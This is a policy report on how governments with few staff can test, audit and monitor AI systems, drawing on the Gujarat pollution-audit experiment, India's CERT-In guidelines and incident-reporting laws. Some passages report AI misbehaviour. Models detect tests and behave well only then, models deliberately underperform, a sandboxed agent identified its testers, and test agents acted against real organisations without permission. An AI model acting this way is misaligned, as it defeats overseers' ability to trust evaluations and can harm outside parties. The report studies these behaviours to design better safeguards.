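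*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* points out that nothing requires anyone to tell Parliament or the public when a developer refuses to let AISI test a model. An institute without legal powers could at least publish a yearly list of the models it asked to test and how the developers responded.

**Models that recognise tests.** The same paper cites research in which models detected evaluations with up to 80% accuracy. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of ordinary tasks, recognises 80% of test tasks as tests, and never misbehaves in those it recognises. Testers would see misbehaviour in only 2% of tasks, and a test of 100 tasks would have a 13% chance of showing none.

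A model can also deliberately underperform in tests. AISI found that models sometimes do this when prompted to, according to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), but that does not show that they do it unprompted. Testers can make tasks look more like real work, compare a model's behaviour with and without obvious signs of a test, and look for sudden drops in ability.

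It's difficult to remove every sign of a test. In April 2026 AISI put an agent (a model that can use tools and carry out tasks by itself) in an isolated test environment. Despite the testers' countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed part of the institute's research history.

**Use inside the company.** Developers' staff may use a model for months before customers see it. The American 30-day window counts back from the release to trusted partners, so it may open after a model has done a lot of work inside the company. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) warned that risks now emerge earlier, during development. AISI wants to help set good practice for this stage but isn't seeking to make it compulsory. An access agreement could give testers an early version when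 the developer's staff start to use it.

AISI tested Mythos Preview before its release in April. Within about a month it received a newer version, which did better in the cyber simulations. A report on the first version would have been out of date by then. The agreement should therefore require the developer to announce updates and let testers quickly repeat the automated tests.

### The safety of the test itself

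In early August 2026, soon after the disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, Meta became the third developer to report that one of its models had breached another company's systems during safety testing, according to Nolan. AISI also had an incident. Its *Incident Report* explains that it had given agents open internet access and switched off some safety filters to find out what the agents could do.

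Cyber Daily reports that agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. The attempts failed and caused no known harm, according to the technical report quoted by Willison (2026). AISI started an investigation within an hour of noticing the activity, which had begun three days earlier, on 25 July. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, lists possible causes from the technical report, including that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they must not do online.

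A testing body with fewer staff than AISI should not give an agent open internet access. It can instead build copies of the websites and services that the test needs, on computers disconnected from the rest of the government's network. It should also tell the agent its limits, have software stop any run that breaks them, and have a person on duty who can shut down everything. A few trial runs can't replace these precautions, because at the rate AISI saw, ten runs would have about a 40% chance of showing no unauthorised action.

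A closed network makes a test less realistic and may make it easier for a model to detect, so the institute will measure some abilities less accurately. That loss of accuracy is reasonable for a public body, which would have to account for any test that attacked a foreign hospital's computers. Even AISI, which has far more money, was still describing unfinished security work in October.

### What a government can test without privileged access

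Most governments will never get a frontier model 30 days before release, but they can still do useful tests with an ordinary customer account. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the China-based World Internet Conference, assessed 24 countries and found that most had made more progress in setting up institutions than in technical evaluation. The assessment relied on public documents, so it may have missed unpublished testing.

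Local languages are the best place to start, because foreign testers are least likely to cover them. Suppose a Kenyan team writes 300 requests for help with fraud, such as a fake message from a mobile-money company, in English and Kiswahili. The model refuses 285 of them in English and 240 in Kiswahili. With samples this large, a gap of 15 percentage points is very unlikely to be due to chance. Fluent speakers should judge the answers, since automated scoring is less reliable in Kiswahili. Two people who each check 60 answers a day could judge all 600 in a week.

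The team should also check that the model is helpful. A model may refuse a harmless question about medicines in one language but answer it in another, or give someone in distress a foreign emergency number. In countries where many people talk to chatbots instead of typing, the team should test speech separately. AISI's RealityTest checks whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when users ask, and it covers both speech and text in five languages.

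Testing a model for local uses needs no special access either. The test with 1,000 pairs of loan applications works the same way whoever made the underlying model. A health ministry could run a clinic chatbot on 300 past cases, with names removed, and have nurses compare its advice with what the patients needed. These tests reveal little about whether the model could help with a cyberattack, but they cover most of what a lender or clinic will use it for.

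Open-weight models allow much deeper testing because a government can download them and try to remove their safeguards through further training, as a criminal might. AISI found that removing dangerous material from the training data of protein-design models worked well as a safeguard, but that further training might undo it. Renting a server with eight AI chips for two weeks costs $8,400 at an assumed $25 an hour, though the largest models may need several servers.

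If leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber ability, a country that tests them also learns roughly what the best closed models could do four to seven months earlier. The same delay means that when AISI reports a new hacking ability in a closed model, banks and hospitals may have about half a year to prepare before anyone can download a model with similar skills.

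### When good institutions may not be enough

The doubts about disclosure in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* apply most strongly to the most capable models. A court can order a company to reveal how a simple sentencing tool works, but if a model can tell when it is being tested, even full access to its files and training records may not show how it will behave in use. If this is right, a well-run institute with strong legal powers could still approve a dangerous model.

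The paper's evidence can't establish this. Its author, Tony Rost, rated six arrangements for overseeing AI, including the US regime for medical devices, AISI and the voluntary commitments of AI companies. He rated the medical regime "strong" and AISI "failing" on one of six measures, whether outsiders can correct or stop a system. But AISI failed because it has no power to block a release, and Parliament could change that however capable the models are. Rost acknowledges that the sample can't separate the effects of weak institutions from those of highly capable models, and that the ratings are one person's judgement. Testing the claim would require a strong regulator that examines frontier models, and none of the six is one.

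Better methods overcame some of the opacity in AISI's tests. AISI found cheating by reading its test records, and allowing more computing revealed abilities that tests with less computing had missed. But agents also acted without permission for three days before anyone noticed, even though AISI is one of the best-equipped government testing bodies in the world.

An institution can also reduce risk without understanding a model. It can bar lenders from letting the loan program move money, require a staged release, or require a way to switch back to an older version. These measures fail only if the model can get around the restrictions as well as the test, which is harder than getting around the test alone.

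When testing stops being informative also depends on the tester. Two examiners at a banking regulator may learn little from testing a model that AISI can still assess fairly well. The examiners should treat a clean result as weak evidence and give the model access to payments or customer accounts only gradually, as experience with it grows.

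## Using outside auditors and other countries' test results

A banking regulator with two examiners can leave much of the testing to others. A private auditor can run the 1,000 pairs of applications through the loan program, a university can write test questions in local languages, and a foreign institute may already have tested the underlying model. The regulator then has to judge whether the auditor did the work and whether the foreign result applies in its own country.

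The regulator should keep four jobs for itself. It should choose the auditor, because a firm that chooses its own auditor can look for a lenient one. It should set the tests, because an auditor could otherwise pick easy ones. It should repeat a sample of the auditor's work. And it should decide what happens to the system, because it has to answer to courts and parliament if a bad product goes on sale.

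### The pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to organise outside audits comes mostly from textile mills. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. The regulator oversaw about 20,000 plants. Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential had been required to file a yearly report from an audit firm, and most chose and paid that firm themselves.

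The system had many formal safeguards. Each audit team needed four members with relevant degrees and had to renew its certificate every two years. No team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. An auditor who filed false reports could lose the right to work.

Many auditors charged so little that they probably weren't taking all the measurements. A proper audit of a textile plant, with three visits and laboratory analysis, cost about 40,000 rupees ($800 at the time). Plants paid 24,000 on average, and people in the trade said that 10,000 to 15,000 was enough to buy a report. The regulator gave the reports only a cursory review because it didn't trust them. Industry sued unsuccessfully to end the audits, arguing that the regulator did nothing with them.

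The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned 233 of them to new rules for 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 kept the old ones.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | A random draw |
| Who pays | The plant | A central pool |
| Fee per audit | 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees |
| Back-checks | None that auditors expected | A random 20% of readings |
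| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on accuracy |

Staff from engineering colleges that never competed for these audits did the back-checks. They arrived unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same points. Near the end of the second year, they also back-checked some plants still under the old rules, so Duflo and colleagues could compare auditors' reports with actual pollution in both groups.

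Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for particulate matter, the soot and dust from boiler chimneys, but the back-checks found that 59% of plants exceeded it. Auditors reported 73% of their readings as between 75% and 100% of the limit, while only 19% of the back-check readings fell in that range. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

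The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported higher pollution under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come only from better firms joining. Auditors under the new rules still misreported some results, placing 39% of particulate readings just under the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

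About six months after the last audits, average emissions were also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones, or about a fifth of the usual spread between readings. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest plants appear to have made most of the cuts, so the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules also enlarge the estimated reduction. It drops to 0.11 standard deviations if the highest 1% of readings are capped, though Duflo and colleagues had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

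Plants cut their pollution because an honest report could lead to penalties. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off the utilities of about one plant in ten, and it reserved its harshest penalties for the worst polluters. Better auditing would probably have achieved much less if the regulator had never punished anyone.

The experiment tested the new rules as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the rules depend on each other. Higher fees without back-checks leave room for bribes, and back-checks alone do little if auditors can still win customers with a reputation for leniency. Random assignment fails if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements. There is weaker, non-randomised evidence for two of the parts. Reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began. Back-checks may also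 have had their own effect, since audit firms that had recently been back-checked reported more accurately at plants under the old rules.

### From smokestacks to AI systems

AI audits have the same conflict of interest. The maker of the loan program wants a clean report, and an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to provide one. A suspiciously low price is also a warning sign here. If a proper examination takes 15 days and an auditor charges for three, the regulator can guess that most of the tests were never done. The regulator can require auditors to disclose their fees at almost no cost.

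Measurement carries over less well from pollution to AI. A smokestack reading has a unit, a standard instrument and a legal limit, but few properties of an AI system have all three. The loan program's approval gap comes close once the regulator has specified the test.

The program is easier to back-check in one respect than a chimney, whose emissions may change between visits. A saved version of the program with fixed settings should give nearly the same answers each time, so the auditor has to keep the version number, the applications and the answers. A back-checker first reruns 100 of the auditor's applications. If many answers differ, either somebody has changed the program or the auditor invented the results. The back-checker then runs 1,000 new pairs. The gaps found in two honest tests of that size would rarely differ by more than about six percentage points, so an auditor who reported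 a one-point gap would have to explain why the back-check found a 12-point gap.

Other parts of an AI audit depend on judgement. Two honest auditors can disagree about whether a lender supervises its program properly or explains its refusals clearly enough. A bonus for agreeing with the back-checker would encourage auditors to guess the back-checker's opinion, so the regulator should pay it only for measurements that someone else can reproduce. Where the audit depends on judgement, the regulator should check facts, such as whether the auditor interviewed the loan officers.

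A back-check can also confirm a misleading result. If a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves well because of it, the auditor and the back-checker will both get the same wrong answer. This is a much more serious problem for frontier models than for the loan program, so back-checkers of frontier models need to design some tests of their own.

Random assignment gives less protection when there are few auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, but a small country may have only three that can test AI, and one of them may already work for the lender. A random draw between the other two still stops the lender from choosing its auditor, but the two firms will soon know each other's clients and can quietly agree to be lenient.

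### Accrediting auditors and paying them

Gujarat's audit teams had the right degrees, but many of their reports were false, so a regulator shouldn't expect too much from qualifications. A practical exam is a better test of competence. The regulator could give each applicant ten small programs, five with planted faults, and ask which are faulty. An applicant who guessed would get nine or more right only about once in a hundred tries. Later, the regulator can slip a program with a planted fault into an auditor's ordinary work, which also tests honesty.

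Universities are well suited to writing tests and doing back-checks, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. Commercial testing firms are better at repeating a standard test many times on schedule. Neither should back-check a company it also sells audits to.

Suppose an auditor's day costs $300. A 15-day audit then costs $4,500, and a fixed fee of $5,000 leaves a modest profit. The pool needs $500,000 a year for 100 audits. Twenty back-checks of five days each add $30,000, or 6%. An equal levy on 40 lenders to cover the $530,000 total would be $13,250 each, and no lender could reduce its bill by choosing a more lenient auditor.

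Back-checking 20% of reports works better against auditors who falsify repeatedly than against those who do it once. An auditor who falsifies one report has a 20% chance of having it back-checked, while one who falsifies ten has an 89% chance of having at least one back-checked. An auditor who loses accreditation loses all future work, so even a poorly funded regulator can impose a serious penalty without collecting a fine.

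The regulator can save more time by designing each test once. Stein and colleagues divide an audit into developing the test, collecting the evidence and judging it. Collecting the evidence takes most of the labour and is the easiest to hand over to outside auditors. If examiners spend 30 days designing a lending test and auditors use it on 20 programs, the design time works out to a day and a half per program.

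Audit rules also fail when companies decide for themselves whether the rules apply to them. Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to publish a yearly bias audit by an independent auditor. Wright, Muenster and colleagues checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024) and found audit reports from only 18. The others may not have broken the law, because an employer can conclude that its software isn't covered, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it is. The problem was milder in Gujarat, where between a quarter and a third of the plants filed no report in the first year under either set of rules, and most of those claimed to be exempt. A regulator with a register of AI systems can avoid much of this by assigning the audits itself.

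### India's guidelines for AI security audits

On 4 November 2026 CERT-In, the Indian government's cybersecurity agency, issued guidelines for AI security audits. Organisations must class every AI system as low, moderate, high or critical risk, according to Business Standard's *Cert-In calls for AI security audits, six-hour incident reporting by firms* (2026). The class depends on how severe an incident could be, how much the system acts on its own, how sensitive and exposed its data are, and whether the damage can be undone. The loan program would presumably be classed as high risk, because it reads thousands of people's bank statements and may decide without a human.

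Audits of every class of system cover the same nine areas, including accountability, data quality and privacy, management of the model's risks, bias and explainability, so the guidelines go well beyond security in the narrow sense. The class is linked to the depth, frequency and independence of the audit, and presumably a critical system needs a more independent auditor than a low-risk system does.

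Organisations must also keep logs for 180 days and synchronise the clocks on all parts of the system so that investigators can reconstruct the order of events. They must be able to trace training data, settings, prompts and changes to the system. This traceability is the most useful requirement for back-checks, because a second tester with the same prompts and settings can repeat the first test.

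CERT-In's guidelines don't name the legal provision behind them, a starting date or any consequence for organisations that ignore them, as Hindustan Times points out in *Cert-In issues AI security audit guidelines, sets 4-tier risk framework* (2026). Yet CERT-In gives small firms and startups no exemptions or easier standards for high-risk and critical systems.

Some of the duties have firmer backing in existing law. Business Standard reports that organisations must tell CERT-In about AI security incidents within six hours. That deadline and the 180-day rule for logs already appear in directions that CERT-In issued in 2022 under section 70B of the Information Technology Act, which carries penalties. A company that hides an attack on its AI system may therefore be breaking the law. But a company that skips the AI audit may face no penalty unless its regulator requires the audit. The banking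 regulator could fix that for lenders by making the audit a condition of their licence.

CERT-In already has a pool of auditors. Its general audit rules, the *Comprehensive Cyber Security Audit Policy Guidelines* (2025), extend to AI platforms and allow only organisations on its approved list to conduct audits, according to *CERT-In issues unified cyber security audit rules*. The list had 231 organisations in January 2026, according to the government's Press Information Bureau. These organisations will presumably do most of the AI audits too, though experience with network security doesn't prepare them to measure bias in lending. India has also started a certificate in AI security for professionals, called CSPAI, as a minister told parliament in July (*India's Cybersecurity Measures Against AI Threats* (2026)).

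According to a summary by the law firm King Stubb & Kasiva, *Comprehensive Cyber Security Audit Policy Guidelines*, the 2025 rules stress the auditor's independence, objectivity and ethical conduct. But the audited organisation normally picks an auditor from the list and pays it. This is very close to Gujarat's old system, in which certified auditors depended on their clients. CERT-In could try assigning auditors at random and paying them from a central pool, starting with critical systems, where there are fewer audits and more is at stake.

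It would also need people for back-checks. If each of the 231 organisations had two staff who could test AI systems, and each of them worked 200 days a year, they could complete 6,160 audits of 15 days each a year. Back-checking a fifth of these would take about 31 full-time examiners.

The 2025 rules require a new audit after every major change to a system (Das, 2025, *The New CERT-In Audit Guidelines*), but a lender that gets no notice of an update to a foreign model won't know that it needs a new audit.

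### Joint tests between institutes

The international network of AI safety institutes, which began in November 2024, lets governments test models together. The members agree on the models, tasks and scoring, then translate the tasks, run them, and have fluent speakers check a sample of the automated scores. The first exercise used one of Meta's open-weight Llama models, a sensible choice because every member could run the same files.

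Joint testing exercises are mainly useful for improving methods. Suppose two institutes give one model the same 300 tasks, and it passes 80% in one laboratory and 70% in the other. The difference may come from the translation, the instructions, the model's settings or a scoring program that handles one language badly. Until the institutes find the cause, a third country shouldn't rely on either result. Finding the cause also helps because the same flaw may affect tests that nobody has compared.

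A joint test doesn't oblige anyone to act. The members publish what they learned, and no developer needs their approval. A small country also gains little lasting skill if it only translates or writes tasks, as Kenya seems to have done. A new member could ask to run at least one shared test on its own rented server and compare the answers with another institute's.

### How drug regulators rely on each other

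Small countries have used the work of foreign medicine regulators for decades. The World Health Organization (WHO) calls this "recognition" when a country accepts another regulator's decision, and "reliance" when the country gives significant weight to the other regulator's assessment but makes its own decision and stays responsible for it.

Under one procedure, the WHO shares its full assessment and inspection reports on a medicine with national regulators if the manufacturer agrees, and the regulators then aim to decide within 90 days whether to approve the medicine. Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia began assessing medicines jointly in 2013. Two countries examine each application, the others review their report, and each government then makes its own decision.

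The relying regulator still has to check that the medicine on sale is the same product the foreign regulator examined, from the same factory and with the same ingredients. It may also ask for proof that the tablets survive local heat and humidity. Local language matters for AI in a similar way, because a safeguard that works in English may fail in a language the testers never tried.

It is harder to confirm that an AI product is the same one a foreign institute tested, because a developer can update a model overnight and customers in two countries may get different filters under the same product name. A country relying on the institute's results therefore needs to know the exact version and settings tested. It also needs the full report, including the time and computing power used, because a short public summary won't show how hard the testers tried. Developers' confidentiality terms often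 prevent this, so the country should ask developers for consent to share reports, as the WHO procedure does.

Recognising other countries' decisions on AI models would be a poor fit for now, because there is usually no decision to recognise. The British and American institutes test models but do not approve them.

Reliance also spreads mistakes, because every country that relies on an institute's result misses whatever the institute missed. Aviation authorities around the world relied heavily on the American certification of the Boeing 737 MAX. After its second crash, in March 2019, China, the EU and many others grounded the aircraft before the United States did. They could do so because they had kept the final decision on whether it could fly.

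### What a small country can accept

In a hypothetical East African country, the shared centre has four testers and 480 testing days a year. Most people there speak Kiswahili, and a minority speaks a language that no foreign institute has tested. Lenders want to use the loan program, which runs on a new foreign model, and a neighbouring country has already approved the program. The day counts in the table are guesses.

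| Foreign result | What the centre does with it | Local work |
|---|---|---|
| An institute found that the model can complete a simulated cyberattack | Accepts it and warns banks | 1 day |
| The same institute found no serious help with biological weapons | Accepts it provisionally, because it can't repeat the test | 2 days to check the version, the methods and the effort |
| The model's safeguards held in English | Treats this as the best case | 12 days to try 300 fraud requests in English and in the minority language |
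| A joint test scored the model's answers in Kiswahili | Accepts the score if local speakers agree with it | 4 days to re-mark 200 answers |
| The neighbour approved the loan program | Accepts the checks on documents and security, but retests fairness | 8 days to run 1,000 pairs with local bank statements |

The work comes to 27 days. A full evaluation of the model and a full examination of the program would have taken 195 days, or about 40% of the centre's annual capacity.

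A government testing centre can rely more on an outside test that finds a dangerous ability than on one that finds none, because a test can show that a model has an ability but can't prove that it lacks one. Spending two days reading the outside report doesn't remove this limit. But a country with four testers has no better option for biological weapons, and it should concentrate its own testing on the risks it can measure.

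The centre should trust the neighbour's fairness results least, because the neighbour's examiners, however good their work, compared the languages of their own country. If the local test shows approval rates of 60% for statements in Kiswahili and 48% for those in the minority language, the centre should keep the program off the market until its maker repairs it, and send the local results to the neighbour.

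Each acceptance also needs an end date. The centre could let it lapse after six months, or as soon as the developer changes the model. It can keep the 300 fraud requests and the 1,000 pairs and have software rerun them after each update, so that testers only have to look at the answers that have changed.

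## Monitoring systems after release

The centre's software can rerun its saved tests after an update, but only if someone tells the centre about it, and the tests detect only the faults they were designed to find. Evidence of other faults has to come from the people who run the system or are affected by its decisions.

### Why a test result goes out of date

The loan program went wrong because its model changed while the product kept its name. A system can also go wrong without an update. TRENDS Research's *The Post-Deployment Monitoring of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of a credit-scoring model that was trained on borrowers' behaviour before the COVID pandemic. The same model can misjudge people whose finances have changed because of the pandemic.

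New users can also expose faults. Anthropic had one of its Claude models run a vending machine as an agent. *Regulating AI Agents* reports that an improved version did much better in Anthropic's own offices, but that the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters.

Mistakes do more harm when an AI system gains access to new tools. If a lender connects its loan-approval program to its payment system, a wrong approval that once went to a loan officer now releases money.

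Agents that work for long periods have more chances to go wrong. If an agent makes a serious mistake in one step out of 1,000 on average, a 50-step test has a 95% chance of finding no mistakes, but the agent has only a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps without one.

The EU's AI Act requires a new assessment when a provider substantially modifies a high-risk system, but TRENDS Research points out that the provider largely decides what counts as substantial. TRENDS Research also cites a 2025 survey in which fewer than half of organisations, and only 9% of small companies, monitored their AI systems in use.

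### Where the evidence comes from

The table lists seven sources of evidence for a small country with 40 lenders. The staff days are guesses.

| Source | What it can reveal | Main weakness | Staff days a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory incident reports | Faults that only the firm can see | Firms may not look, or may keep quiet | 30, for 60 reports |
| Complaints | Harm that automatic monitors miss | People may not know that a program refused them | 40, for 2,000 complaints |
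| Whistleblowers | Concealment | Tips are rare and need careful checking | 15, for three cases |
| Press and court records | Serious harm, often with documents | They come late and favour famous products | 25, at an hour a day |
| Firms' usage data | Gradual changes, and how many people they affect | The firm compiles the figures | 20, for quarterly figures from each lender |
| Test purchases | How a product treats an ordinary customer | Samples are small | 30, for ten products |
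| Repeated public tests | Changes since the last test | Firms can tune their products to the test | 12, for one test a month |

The total is 172 days, less than one person's working year. It leaves out investigations, which cost far more per case.

A regulator that can afford only two of these should probably start with complaints and usage data, because each makes up for a weakness in the other. One refused applicant's complaint proves little, but if complaints about the loan program jump from two a month to twelve, the regulator has a reason to check the lender's approval rates. The firm's automatic monitoring can't replace complaints. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

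In a test purchase, an examiner poses as an ordinary customer and so gets the same version of the system that customers get. Testing the loan program this way would require made-up applicants, which the law may have to permit.

Whistleblowers need legal protection. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the EU's whistleblower directive explicitly covers violations of the AI Act from 2 August 2026. California's attorney general will publish anonymised yearly reports on whistleblowing at frontier AI developers from 2027. A regulator without a whistleblower protection law can at least accept anonymous tips.

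Some useful evidence is free, such as the conversations with AI systems that users post online. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how outsiders could detect AI systems that escape human control, rates these conversations as both easy to collect and highly informative. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has already used them to document hundreds of incidents. However, a user can fake a conversation or leave out the instruction that provoked the answer, so an examiner should try to reproduce it before acting.

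### Designing an incident report

Suppose the foreign update has just cut the approval rate for minority-language applicants from 60% to 48%. A rule that gets this to the regulator has to settle six things:

1. What triggers a report. As in the register, the lender should report facts rather than legal opinions, for example a fall of more than five percentage points in one group's approval rate from one month to the next. A lender with 10,000 such applicants a month would almost never see a five-point fall by chance. One with 100 would see it about one month in four, so the regulator should combine the figures of small lenders that use the same program.
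2. Who reports. The lender does, because it holds the approval figures. The program's maker should also report any fault it confirms at one customer, because other lenders use the same program.
3. The deadline. Three days for a short notice and 15 days for a fuller report seem reasonable. India's six-hour rule suits a break-in that is still going on, but a lender can't explain a change in approvals in an afternoon. A deadline that starts when the lender discovers the problem also rewards a lender for not looking, so the monthly calculation has to be compulsory too.
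4. What the report contains. The first notice should fit on one page.
5. Who investigates. The banking regulator reads every report. It asks the shared centre for a tester when many people are affected or when two reports name the same model. Six investigations of five days each would take 30 days a year.
6. What the public sees. Within 90 days the regulator publishes the name of the system, the harm, the cause if known and the repair. It leaves out applicants' names and anything that would help an attacker.

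The lender's first notice might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Dates | Began about 1 May (estimate); noticed 3 June; harm continuing |
| System | Register number and version of the loan program, name and version of the underlying model |
| Recent changes | None by the lender or the maker; update by the model's developer suspected |
| What happened | Approvals for minority-language applicants fell from 60% to 48% |
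| People affected | About 1,200 extra refusals a month |
| How the lender found out | Monthly approval figures |
| Action so far | Loan officers review every refusal in this group |
| Cause | Unknown |

Small choices in such a form affect what it records. Sidhu and colleagues compared designs from the European Commission, the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and CSET (a research centre at Georgetown University). The Commission's form has a field for an end date but doesn't specify whether that means the day of the repair or the day the harm stopped. It also focuses on harm to users. The loan program's user is the lender, so a form like this could miss harm to the refused applicants.

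The OECD and CSET designs require detailed causes from the start, while the Commission leaves the definite cause to a final report. The Commission's approach suits a small regulator better because a lender that must name a cause within three days will guess.

The regulator should also avoid inventing its own incident categories. *ISO/IEC 25870*, a presentation from the US standards institute NIST, describes an international standard for incident data that is being drafted to stay compatible with the OECD's framework.

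### What the EU and California require

The EU and California have two of the most developed sets of rules for reporting AI incidents. California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. According to METR (2026), an American organisation that evaluates AI models, the law covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, but most of its duties apply only to those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

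| | EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | The provider, to a market surveillance authority | The frontier developer, to the state's emergency services office |
| Trigger | Serious harm, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | Injury or death after someone steals or alters a model, or after its developer loses control of it; a catastrophe; a model that deceives its developer and so makes one more likely |
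| Deadline | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Near misses | Generally not covered | Only the deception trigger |
| Publication of each report | Not required | Not required |

The triggers and deadlines come from Sidhu and colleagues. A catastrophe under SB 53 means more than 50 people dead or injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. IAPP notes that New York has passed a similar law with a shorter reporting deadline.

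The loan program would never meet California's test. In the EU, its refusals might count as serious incidents if they broke anti-discrimination law, but only once the rules for listed high-risk uses, such as credit scoring, apply. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives that date as 2 December 2027. The bank still lists the European Commission's guidance on reporting serious incidents as a draft.

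Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". But the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that lawmakers wrote the definition of a serious incident for systems with a specific purpose and never adapted it to models. For example, a developer may see its model give someone dangerous instructions but never learn whether anyone used them.

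### Near misses and many small harms

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sets out eight criteria for deciding which incidents need international attention, tests them on ten cases and compares them with the two laws. Ten cases is a small sample, and other assessors might have judged some of them differently. But the gaps the paper identifies are in the wording of the laws, so anyone can check them.

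Both laws generally don't require a report until harm has occurred. If a thief copies a frontier model, SB 53 doesn't require the theft to be reported as a critical safety incident until someone is injured or killed. In public health, by contrast, a country must notify the World Health Organization of even a single case of smallpox. Aviation investigators examine near misses under a no-blame rule.

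*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes that the EU require reports of all types of incident and encourage firms to disclose near misses, for example by protecting them from liability. The protection is a good idea, but a small regulator couldn't cope with every report. If near misses outnumber the 60 serious incidents by 50 to one, reading every report at half a day each would take 1,530 days a year, or nearly eight people. The regulator would do better to name a few kinds of event that firms must report at once, such as the theft of a model or an agent exceeding its permissions.

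The laws also treat each incident separately. At the peak of the Grok episode, users made about 6,700 sexualised images an hour without the consent of the people shown. Gomez and colleagues rate a single image as moderate harm and the whole episode as severe. The loan program has the same problem, since each refusal letter looks ordinary and the fault is visible only when all 1,200 are examined together.

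DORA, the EU's regulation on banks' computer systems, requires firms to add together related incidents with the same root cause. It also uses thresholds that a firm can measure, such as 100,000 affected clients or a disruption of more than 24 hours. Under California's SB 53, by contrast, a breach that caused psychological harm to 10,000 people could fall below both the casualty and the damage thresholds.

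Some harm has no clear beginning, so a rule built around single events would either never apply to it or apply every day. Gomez and colleagues cite an OpenAI estimate that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. They suggest copying banks, which expect some fraud and raise an alarm when losses exceed a set level. A chatbot company would report the same measure every month, and an abnormal rise would count as an incident. The weakness of this approach is that it accepts all harm below the threshold, so the regulator, not the company, should set the threshold.

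### What incident counts can't show

The AI Incident Database, a public collection that began in 2020, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. This 55% rise in recorded incidents doesn't show that harm from AI rose by the same amount.

If 1,000 incidents happen each year and the database records 5% of them in the first year and 10% in the second, its count doubles from 50 to 100 while the number of incidents stays the same. Even if incidents fall to 800 in the second year, the count rises from 50 to 80. An increase in coverage from 5% to only 7.8% could explain the whole of the actual rise in recorded incidents.

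Coverage of AI incidents is uneven. One incident database has human editors check each submission, which improves quality, but Stanford HAI notes that it leans towards English-language media and highly visible cases. A faulty lending program in a small country could harm thousands of people without appearing in it. The OECD's monitor, which automatically collects news reports in several languages, counted 435 incidents in January 2026, more than the first database recorded in all of 2025.

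The two databases also differ in what they count as one incident. Schwab and colleagues report that the British institute recorded nineteen events across ten runs in which its test agents acted without permission. A database could record these as one incident, ten or nineteen. Editors also have to decide how much AI must contribute to an event for it to count. A recent entry in the AI Incident Database concerns a police officer who reportedly used a licence-plate reader to track a woman, where the officer's intent mattered more than any fault in the software. Editors also keep adding incidents to past years, according to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025).

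In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) explain that a raw count of incidents depends on how readily people report them, how much people use AI, and how often each use causes harm. They tried to separate these factors for American users who discuss suicide or self-harm with chatbots. They found 77 matching entries for 2025 in the OECD's monitor. After they removed duplicates and general articles, three incidents involving four people remained.

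They then estimated the underlying numbers from company figures and surveys. Conversations of this kind rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. Those in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, but fell from 60% to 33% of the total. The estimate relies heavily on applying OpenAI's figures to other companies' chatbots, and Mengesha and colleagues give only a 59% probability to their conclusion that use grew while harm per conversation fell. A regulator that knew only the number of harmful conversations might conclude that chatbots had become worse, when the main cause of the increase was wider use.

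A regulator can estimate how many incidents its records miss by comparing two lists. Suppose complaints reveal 60 incidents in a year, test purchases and court records reveal 40, and six incidents are on both lists. Complaints then caught six of the 40, or 15%. If they caught 15% of all incidents, the true total is about 400. If complaints reveal 120 incidents the next year, and the other list again has 40, with 12 on both, the estimate is still 400. The rise in complaints is then probably due to more reporting, not more incidents. This method works only if the two lists are independent. If dramatic cases tend to appear on both, the true total is higher than the estimate.

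### India's proposed incident system

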